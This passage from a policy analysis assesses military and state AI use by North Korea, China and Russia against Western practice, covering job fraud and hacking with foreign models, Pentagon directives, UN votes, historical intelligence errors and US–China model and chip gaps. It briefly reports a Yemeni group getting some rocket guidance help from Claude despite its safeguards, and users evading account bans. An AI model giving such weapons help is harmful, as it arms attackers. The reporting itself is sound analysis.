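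That conclusion may go too far. Anthropic sees only what people ask Claude, and competent programmers also give it routine work. Workers who needed little help would barely show up in the data. But even a weaker version of the claim matters, because North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send out. If a model can do much of the job, the government can use less skilled people, and each of them can hold several jobs at once.

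The FBI estimates the schemes bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Anthropic says this money funds weapons programmes. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) reports that some of it can also pay for ports and other infrastructure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the income depends on AI.

The same article describes a North Korean worker who used a language model to answer questions in an interview with an AI-focused organisation. About 20 other companies, all offering jobs in AI development, showed interest in the worker that day. The story comes from an investigator's unpublished notes, so outsiders can't check it. The article also reports that the workers began using deepfakes more in the third quarter of 2025, and that some have permission to steal their employers' intellectual property. New AI research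 units in North Korea, including an intelligence agency's Research Center 227, may use the skills these workers acquire.

### Hacking, and the problem of attribution

North Korean hackers use commercial models too. OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025) describes banned accounts whose users researched phishing, malware and cryptocurrency targets. OpenAI said the accounts were "potentially" associated with known North Korean groups.

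An Axios headline links the accounts banned over job fraud to North Korea, but OpenAI (2025) said that it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities, only that their behaviour fitted the North Korean schemes. In another case, Korean-speaking users tried to develop malware with ChatGPT. Their working hours and techniques matched those of North Korean hackers who had targeted South Korean diplomatic missions, but OpenAI could not independently confirm who they were.

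Any one of these attributions could be wrong, but it is much less likely that all of them are, because Anthropic, OpenAI and the investigator cited by 38 North describe similar behaviour from different vantage points. But they exchange information and rely on some of the same public reporting, so their accounts are not fully independent.

The evidence for AI propaganda is much weaker. Korea Daily's *Not just nukes* reports warnings that North Korea could flood South Korea with convincing fabrications, but says no major incident has been confirmed. Deepfakes circulated during a South Korean presidential election, but 38 North notes that they were linked to people inside South Korea.

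### Why access matters more than speed

North Korea gets its most capable AI from abroad, so foreign developers affect it mainly by controlling who can use their models. If American companies slowed down, North Korea would have to wait longer for better models to misuse, and it would not overtake those companies. A powerful model with weak checks could help North Korea's hackers and IT workers as soon as they opened an account.

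OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, but blocking a country's internet addresses is not enough, because many of North Korea's hackers work elsewhere. CSIS's *Hidden Enablers* identifies Shenyang and other cities in north-eastern China as major hubs, and says that Russia has supplied North Korea with an internet connection since 2017. Developers therefore also have to monitor users' behaviour and share information with other companies. Anthropic found the IT workers' accounts through public reporting and private exchanges of intelligence.

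Anthropic banned those accounts and says it also stopped a sophisticated North Korean group from establishing itself on its platform. *Crims laud Claude, use Anthropic's AI to plant ransomware* notes that this was the report's only example of successful prevention, and compares account bans to a game of Whack-a-Mole. The criticism is fair, since a banned user can return under another name. But each ban delays the user and may give the developer clues for finding the next account.

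A case from Yemen suggests what a poorly equipped weapons programme could gain from a foreign model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. None of the six weapons cases in the report was North Korean, but this is only mildly reassuring because the report covers only the most notable cases that Anthropic detected.

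Cloud companies can also rent out the kind of chips that North Korea cannot legally buy. 38 North recommended in 2024 that governments talk to these companies about screening new customers more carefully.

A North Korean who got a job at an AI company might also be able to steal a model's weights. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so theft could give North Korea a model it could not build itself. Nobody has publicly reported such a theft, but North Korean workers' interest in AI jobs makes it reasonable for developers to guard against one. Such precautions would not stop North Korea from running an open-weight model on its own computers.

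### Grades for North Korea

| Use of AI | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drones | Stated aim | Only state media vouch for the AI, and they have not said what it does |
| Battle simulation | Stated aim | A research paper exists, but there is no sign that the army uses the software |
| Automated nuclear launch | None | The danger is an inference from doctrine |
| Job fraud with foreign models | Fielded | AI companies and an outside investigator describe it in use |
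| Hacking with foreign models | Fielded | Several disclosures point to North Korea, though attribution is less certain |
| AI propaganda aimed at South Korea | None | No major incident has been confirmed |

No North Korean law, military rule, developer's safeguard or outside test that limits military AI is publicly known. This is almost no evidence that none exist, because such a secretive state would rarely publish its safeguards even if it had some. The fraud is better evidence, but it only indicates that the government ignores limits set by foreign companies, not when a North Korean soldier may launch a drone.

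The claim that AI development in North Korea is "unrestricted" is therefore plausible but unproven. Even if true, it is a weak argument against safety requirements in the West, because North Korea is not competing to build frontier models, and stricter checks on who uses Western models would make its best-documented abuses harder.

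## Checking the verdicts against Western practice and past errors

No country fully constrains its military AI, so the verdicts on China, Russia and North Korea should be compared with what the United States and its partners do. They should also be checked against past errors, because Western governments have misjudged secretive rivals before. They once expected hundreds of missiles that did not exist, and in another case missed most of a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

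### What the Pentagon's directive allows

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. The revised text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, hardware and software checks, and training. Most weapons that would choose their own targets need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

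When the revised directive came out, a Pentagon official told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. It also does not require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a US government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term". A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then finds its own target.

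The directive exempts cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines and any system that is not itself a weapon. The last exemption may matter most. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon in its own right. Under a narrower definition of a weapon, the directive does not cover the kind of decision software that the PLA has been trying to buy and that American forces already use.

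The senior review has had little visible effect. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense notes that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or some had received waivers, which the deputy secretary can grant "in cases of urgent military need". An American copy of Russia's V2U drone, with no modem and no way to recall it, could enter service, but only if it passed the review or received a waiver.

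### Looser rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing from 94 people to 46. The realistic tests promised in the directive depend partly on that office. In July Hegseth told the services to treat small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. A January 2026 strategy memo went further, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Western papers on the PLA would probably quote the same statement widely if a Chinese general had made it.

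In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump then gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive itself and required yearly reviews afterwards. The aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect soldiers and allies if it shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The requirements described above come from the 2023 text, and a later version could weaken them.

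A revision need not be bad. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the directive's terms as unclear and recommends updating them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the policy sets no specific testing protocols for newer AI. Meanwhile, the Arms Control Association reports that the Senate panel's draft defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer drop the requirement alone.

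In September 2026 Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command for these weapons. It is supposed to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists the early milestones, which cover career fields, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, but not testing or human approval. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

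The evidence on targeting doctrine is weaker. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) ("Media: Pentagon allows AI a greater role in choosing future military targets") cites Western coverage of an internal document. By its account, humans initiate actions under current rules, but AI might later initiate them under human control. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with a motive to circulate this, so the report deserves as much caution as a Global Times article about the PLA, though the likely bias runs the other way.

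America's partners use similarly vague language. The Cove, an Australian army website, identifies three different policy wordings among Australia's partners. Britain's 2022 policy rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", which again leaves open what counts as "appropriate". The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, as Russia's draft law does.

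### Ukraine's reported "Terminator mode"

In June 2026 a report claimed that Ukraine had tested drones that killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the test took place around mid-2024 near the town of Chasiv Yar. Ten drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked without a person taking part in the final decision.

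The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and officially has no such systems in service. A developer has commercial reasons to say his product works, and nobody has published wreckage, footage or the software, so the drone, like the Chinese P60 vehicle, cannot count as "tested". The evidence for Russia's V2U is much better, though partly because Ukraine publishes what it finds in Russian drones.

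The claim is still plausible, because Ukraine has the engineers and the motive, and it faces jamming. Small Wars Journal says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the last stage of an interception. That can't be true of all AI, because Ukrainian units openly use drones that lock on to a target and steer themselves into it. The prohibition presumably covers choosing the target.

It is also unclear whether the test would be the first of its kind. In 2021 a UN panel described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya as programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. The panel did not establish that a drone operating this way had killed anyone.

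### Votes and declarations

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, votes first, and the full Assembly votes weeks later.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | US | China | Russia | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Abstained | Against | Abstained |
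| December 2024, Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Abstained | Against | Against |
| December 2025, Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained | Against | Against |

In autumn 2026 the resolution received 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Small changes in these totals mean little. In 2024, five states not counted in favour in committee voted yes in the Assembly, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. In 2025, support rose from 156 in committee to 164 within a month.

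The American switch in 2025 matters more. The United States had supported the resolution twice, then voted against it alongside Russia, North Korea, Israel, Belarus and Burundi. The directive was the same before and after the switch. Votes reflect a government's diplomacy and are poor evidence of how its weapons work. Supporters did not promise to give up any weapon either. The 2025 text asks states to finish the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations".

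Another vote that day supports the same point. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records that a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against it alongside Russia and North Korea, although all three Western governments had already said that humans would keep control of their nuclear weapons. China did not vote against it. The United States, Russia and North Korea, but again not China, also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 to 5.

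Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states abstained in the 2024 UN vote on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). Countries near Russia evidently did not want to rule out weapons they might need.

Separate talks in Geneva have moved slowly. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining these weapons. In November, negotiators committed to developing rules by 2028, according to an Associated Press report carried by Arab News (2026). American and Russian opposition weakened the agreement, as CNA reports, and left open whether those rules would be binding.

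The United States and China have also stopped endorsing the documents produced by the summits on responsible military AI. They were among the roughly 60 states that endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in 2023, to which the organisers had not invited Russia. About as many states endorsed the Seoul document in 2024, including the United States but not China. In Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, Reuters reported. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. North Korea has endorsed none of the three documents.

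### The same four questions for everyone

Almost every state discussed here, including China, Russia, North Korea and Ukraine, is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States is not a party, but the Pentagon's own rules require similar reviews. No state has to publish the results, and the attacks on Kharkiv's petrol stations suggest that the duty does little to restrain Russia.

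| State | Law | Armed forces' own rules | Developers' safeguards | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Treaty duty to review weapons; no specific limit on military AI known | Promises of human control; no published rule on approving attacks | Removable once a model runs on a sealed network | None known |
| Russia | Same treaty duty; draft AI law exempts defence | None known; some drones cannot be recalled | None in the free software it uses | Only by Ukrainian engineers, on wreckage |
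| North Korea | Same treaty duty; nothing else known | None known | Foreign companies' bans, which it evades | None known |
| United States | Human-judgment requirement in a Senate draft, not in force | Published directive, with exemptions and waivers | Some, which the Pentagon disputes | A test office inside the Pentagon that also reports to Congress |
| Ukraine | Same treaty duty; nothing specific known | Official position that humans choose targets | One developer says he built a mode without oversight | None known |

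The table weakens one of the complaints against China. No published PLA rule sets out when a person must approve an attack, but the American directive doesn't either. The Pentagon has, however, published a procedure, so an outsider can at least ask whether a given weapon went through it.

The larger difference is that people in the United States can object openly. A senator can demand an explanation of a rule change, a newspaper can obtain a memo, and a company can publicly refuse a contract term, as Anthropic did. These checks don't guarantee safer weapons, but China, Russia and North Korea have no known equivalent. This is the strongest reason for calling those states less restricted, though it depends on US institutions that the Pentagon's recent changes have partly weakened.

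### Missiles that were not there

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, a missile that could reach America, and two months later used a version of it to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies began forecasting how many such missiles the Soviets would deploy.

| Date of US estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Possibly 500 in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest |
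| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers at that time |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |
| Actual number in 1961 | 4 launchers at the only operational base |

The forecast of February 1960 was therefore 35 to 50 times too high. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed Soviet advantage, which politicians called the "missile gap", but the United States was actually ahead.

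The analysts thought their estimates were prudent. They had almost no evidence of production, so they asked how many missiles Soviet factories could build if the leadership made missiles a priority. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged high estimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. But the R-7 missile took hours to fuel and needed an enormous launch pad, so Moscow built a handful and waited for a better design. The analysts had estimated Soviet capacity fairly well but misjudged how the Soviets would use it.

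The error lasted partly because some of the people involved stood to gain from it. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest figures, while the Army and Navy gave much lower ones. Senator Stuart Symington, a leading critic of President Eisenhower's defence policy, got some of his information from an executive at Convair, which built the American Atlas missile.

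Secret U-2 flights had given Eisenhower photographs that showed no large missile deployment, but he would not reveal the flights to win the argument. The Air Force replied that the missiles were hidden or in places the planes had not photographed. The historian Fred Kaplan describes Air Force analysts suspecting missiles inside medieval towers and a Crimean War memorial.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the planes had photographed 30% of the places where missiles could stand. If the Soviets had 25 sites scattered at random, the chance of missing every one would be 0.7 to the 25th power, or about 1 in 7,500. With only two sites, it would be 49%. The photographs could therefore nearly rule out a large force, but not a small one. They could not rule out even a large force if the Soviets knew which places the planes could not reach and put all their missiles there, which is why the argument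 that missiles were hidden was so hard to refute.

Satellites first returned film in August 1960, and a year later their coverage was good enough to settle the matter and bring the estimate down. There had been earlier signs that the estimate was too high. The Soviets flew few long-range tests for a country supposedly about to deploy hundreds of missiles. Nobody found the railway lines and launch pads that the R-7 needed, and analysts kept pushing back the date of the expected surge.

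### Germs that were

The opposite error lasted longer. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling germ weapons. Within two years it had set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to develop and produce these weapons.

Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said the whole programme employed about 60,000 people. He also said that one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could make 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year. These are one man's figures and may be high. But President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and American contractors helped dismantle the Stepnogorsk plant.

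American officials did suspect cheating and publicly accused Moscow of it in the 1980s, but they missed its scale. Western agencies watched several military sites but did not understand Biopreparat's role until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

The mistake was easy to make because the treaty had no inspections, and fermenters for growing vaccine bacteria look much like fermenters for growing biological weapons. The United States had abandoned its own programme in 1969, partly because its leaders saw little military use for such weapons, and some Americans assumed that Soviet generals agreed.

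The best clue came from an accident in April 1979, when at least 66 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, among others, found the explanation plausible. After the Soviet collapse, Meselson's team mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Comparing an early map of the deaths with wind records would have exposed the lie. Other clues included production capacity beyond what vaccines required, chambers for testing sprayed germs, and capable scientists who stopped publishing.

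Washington made both errors at once. In 1981 it accused the Soviets of supplying poison that fell on South-East Asian villages as "yellow rain". The yellow spots were mostly bee droppings, and the failed accusation made true accusations easier to dismiss.

The Soviets also misjudged the Americans. Alibek writes that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were secretly breaking the treaty too, until a tour of former American weapons sites in December 1991 persuaded him otherwise. They were building the largest germ weapons programme in history, and they had a version of the argument now made about Chinese AI, that a rival without restraints left them no choice.

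### Which error AI analysts may be making

Vagle's comparison of the fear of Chinese AI to the missile gap fits some of the evidence. A list of 9,000 PLA procurement requests, like an estimate of factory capacity, shows what a military could have if everything went to plan. Much of the alarm is also spread by people who stand to gain from it, including arms makers, AI companies and officials seeking budgets.

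Analysts can already look for signs of overestimation. Many of the PLA's requests had deadlines short enough that suppliers should have delivered the products by mid-2025. If units are still not training with anything similar in 2027, most of the requests probably never produced fielded systems. Other signs would be PLA offices that keep requesting the same basic system, swarms that work only in clear weather without jamming, and forecasts that push back the date of a decisive Chinese capability each year.

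Concealment would leave different signs. Researchers who had regularly published on drone control or cyber operations might stop publishing. Data centres might draw far more power than any known model or customer explains, or chips might go to organisations with no visible products. The explanation given for an accident might not fit the victims or the damage. Testimony from an insider would be stronger evidence than any of these, as it was with Biopreparat.

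Some signs already exist but are ambiguous. The PLA documents that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, which might be due to secrecy or routine housekeeping. Alibaba keeps its strongest model closed, as American companies do, and probably for the same commercial reasons. A careful reader should give very little weight to one such sign, but a good deal to several that appear together in one field without a commercial explanation.

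The two histories also apply to different parts of the problem. Training a frontier model takes large buildings, a lot of power and thousands of chips, so a vast secret effort would be almost as hard to hide as a missile base. Running a finished model takes much less, and satellite images can't show what a program is allowed to do. Concealment is therefore a bigger worry for military uses of AI than for frontier training.

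Outsiders could also overestimate how reckless a rival is, since a state can hide strict rules as well as weapons. A captured Chinese drone that required an operator's approval, or the court-martial of an officer for bypassing that step, would be evidence that Western analysts had again perceived a gap that did not exist.

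## Measuring how far behind the three states are

An army without rules for its AI is more dangerous if the AI is good, so the argument against Western constraints depends partly on how far behind these states are. China's progress has been measured many times, with conflicting results. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October, put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at around 3%, the lowest on record. By December, Chinese technology writers were asking why every Chinese model had dropped out of the top ten in a leading ranking. These results can both be right because they are based on different measures.

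### Why the measurements disagree

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks into an index from 0 to 100. In December the top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, led the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, by 18 points, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) ("Chinese models all fall out of the top 10: has the gap widened again?"). In January the gap between the best American and Chinese models had been 4 points. M4 scored 47, level with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026).

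Much of that change comes from revisions to the tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index in October, the gap between the leader and Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 3 points to 12. Most of the new index relies on questions or answers that developers can't see, so they can't tune a model to them. It also gives more weight to long tasks in science and software, where Chinese models are weaker, so the jump doesn't prove that anyone gamed the old tests. The other 6 points are harder to attribute to the revision, because the best American score rose by 7 in little more than a month while the best Chinese score rose by 1.

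The gap is much smaller when measured by user votes. On Arena, where people compare anonymous answers, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in late November with 1,527 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1,488, according to IT之家. On this type of scale, a 39-point difference means users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Most people's questions are probably too easy to reveal a larger difference between the two models.

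The difference is also about 2.6% of the leader's score, but that percentage means very little, because adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut it to 1.5% without changing any of the predicted votes. Figures such as China Daily's 3%, or the 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what scale they are based on.

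A gap in months is easier to interpret but takes more work to calculate. CAISI (2026), the American government testers, borrowed a method from school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI fits all the abilities and difficulties together, then finds when an American model first matched the Chinese model's ability.

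By this method, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026. On benchmarks DeepSeek selected, it looked only two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some were private. It scored V4 Pro at 800 points and the American GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, V4 Pro would solve it about 24% of the time.

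In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) separates two questions that such figures often mix together. The first is when American models were as good as the Chinese model is now. The second is when Chinese models will match today's best American one, which requires a forecast. Scaling01 tried to answer both for Kimi K3, whose release in July prompted Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Scaling01 used the old Artificial Analysis index and one from the research group Epoch AI that accounts for how hard each benchmark is.

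| What was compared | Calculated by | Chinese lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tests DeepSeek chose | CAISI, from DeepSeek's data | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's tests | CAISI | About 8 |
| Kimi K3, on the old Artificial Analysis index | scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3, on Epoch's index | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Best Chinese models since 2023, on Epoch's index | Epoch AI | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
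| Forecast time for Chinese models to match Claude Mythos Preview | scaling01 | 11 |

Release dates understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and even after the announcement only selected partners could use it. Scaling01 says American companies also test for safety more thoroughly before release, which could hide another month of the lead. Chinese companies may hold models back too.

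For late 2026, the fairest estimate seems to be that China's released models lag America's by six to nine months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a lag of up to nine months, which matches the top of that range. Extrapolating much further would be unwise, because in July the trend lines on the old Artificial Analysis index had China overtaking America in late 2027, while those on Epoch's index never crossed.

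### Computing power

America's advantage in computing power is far larger than its lead in models. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's May paper on competition with China, cites a projection, based on Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The comparison excludes China's other chipmakers and the foreign chips that Chinese companies use, but it also excludes the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. A second study cited in the paper estimates that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

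Spending differs on a similar scale. Chan (2026) testified to a US House committee, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Huxiu cites an estimate that one leading American developer has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, over 36 times DeepSeek's computing power.

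Extra computing power improves a model surprisingly little when a company uses it badly, which helps explain why such a large advantage has produced a lead of only eight months. By Epoch's rough estimates, xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 in 2025 as Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max. Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch's index and Qwen3-Max scored 145, a difference within the margin of error.

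Chips still matter once a model is finished, because they determine how many copies can run at once. MiniMax says it designed M4 around Chinese chips. The company reports that M4 on Huawei's 950DT produces three times as much output as Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, although the Huawei chip has 13% of the GB300's computing power (Paul, 2026, *MiniMax unveils M4, claiming multimodal frontier-level AI built for constrained hardware*). This comparison involves different models as well as different chips, so it does not show that the Huawei chip is better. Chinese models are also not always efficient. On the Artificial Analysis tests, GLM-5.4 costs $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores higher and costs $1.01.

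### What keeps China close

Chinese companies learn a great deal from published research, including each other's. Z.ai, for example, adopted DeepSeek's method for reducing the computation a model needs on long texts. Open weights also help, since a company can examine a competitor's model directly. Chan points out that China has plenty of its own talent. Its researchers made up as much as half of those at a leading AI conference in 2022.

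Distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers or has the stronger model grade the weaker one's work, is more controversial. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers, and OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the weak results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on hacking tests fit the accusation.

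Nobody outside the companies knows how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Scaling01 noticed that Chinese scores began rising faster than American ones in the autumn of 2025, but admits that this could have other causes, since following is easier than leading. Chan thinks distillation is serious but improves a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories have made real innovations. Distillation also can't put a laboratory ahead, at least in the abilities it copies, because someone else has to build the stronger model first.

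The third source of help is American chips. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in South-East Asian data centres, on chips they could not legally import into China. As of May 2026 this was allowed, because American export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

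### Export controls since 2019

The first Trump administration stopped ASML, a Dutch company, from selling China the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns. It also cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that had been making its chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools to China.

The 2022 rule restricted chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was as powerful but had a slower connection, and DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on it. In October 2023 Washington removed connection speed from the criteria, which blocked the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much weaker for training but good for running finished models. In December 2024 Washington added high-bandwidth memory, which every advanced AI chip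 needs, and more manufacturing equipment to the controls.

Since then the US has tightened its export controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences to sell the H20 to China, which left Nvidia with billions of dollars of unsold stock. A few months later it agreed to grant the licences. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

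The controls seem to slow China down. Executives at Chinese laboratories say the chip shortage is a main obstacle, although their government maintains that the controls are futile. Without the most precise chip-printing machines, Chinese factories have to make several passes with older ones, which raises costs and ruins more chips. But the controls have also given Beijing a reason to replace American suppliers. Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. Chan expects the controls to slow China in the near term but perhaps speed up its chipmaking later.

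American restrictions may also have encouraged Chinese companies to publish weights. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese developers copied open language-model code more often around the time of major restrictions. The weekly rise was 0.143 copies per project, compared with 0.012 for American developers. This is only a correlation, and ChatGPT, released within two months of the October 2022 rules, would have raised interest in language models anyway.

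### Anthropic's two futures

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the loopholes involving smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking tools, and has made distillation harder. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, Washington has done little or loosened the rules, and China is only a few months behind and is putting AI to use faster.

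More chips let a company run more experiments and find better methods, and its models then help build their successors. Huxiu reports that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from less than 1%. If models keep doing more of this work, a lead in models could plausibly grow by itself.

Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends. Chinese companies sell cheaper alternatives to Claude, and the distillation campaigns copy it. The paper is still worth considering, but its range needs support from people with less to gain. Epoch's largest measured gap since 2023 was 14 months, so there is a precedent for a 12-month lead but not for a 24-month one. Chan, at the Brookings Institution, puts the current lag at "several months or more" and expects China to keep making progress despite the controls. The widening of the gap since October fits Anthropic's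 first scenario better than its second, but two months of scores are weak evidence for a forecast about 2028.

### A model lead is not a military lead

A better model helps most directly in cyber operations, where it does much of the work itself. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. It never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average (UK AISI / CAISI). In a simulated attack on a company, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the American models.

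That lead may not last long. Anthropic's testers, quoted in Willison (2026), found that China's GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials on a hard private test, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Earlier models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had never succeeded. So an ability that Anthropic had released only to selected partners in April was available in a downloadable Chinese model by the end of September. A lag of several months does little to protect a hospital with unpatched computers.

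Anthropic says that a government could deploy a new model's abilities in "weeks, not years". That is believable for hacking, but most military hardware would take much longer because somebody has to build the drones, train the crews and fit the software to both.

China is better placed to do the building. One company, Unitree, made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the supply chains for electric cars, phones and batteries provide many of the parts that robots need. China also added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind. Even if it ran at an average of only a fifth of its maximum output, this new capacity would supply 108 gigawatts, more than twice what all American data centres are expected to use in 2030. But extra electricity cannot make up for China's shortage of chips, which for now the United States has while being short of electricity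 itself.

Russia is the clearest example of a country that can lead in military experience with AI without leading in model development. It has no known model near the frontier, yet its army has more experience using AI-guided drones in combat than either the American or the Chinese army.

### Models that Russia and North Korea did not build

In Russia, the state-controlled bank Sber makes the language model GigaChat, and the search company Yandex makes YandexGPT. Neither is in the Artificial Analysis top ten, and there is no reliable estimate of how many months behind they are. North Korea is not known to have released any general-purpose model that outsiders could test.

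The models that the three states build are a poor guide to what they can use, because anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found both about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at six to ten months through most of 2025. On general ability, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months in early 2026. Open-weight models looked weaker in Artificial Analysis's October scores, where the best of them got 32, compared with 58 for the leader and 36 for Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

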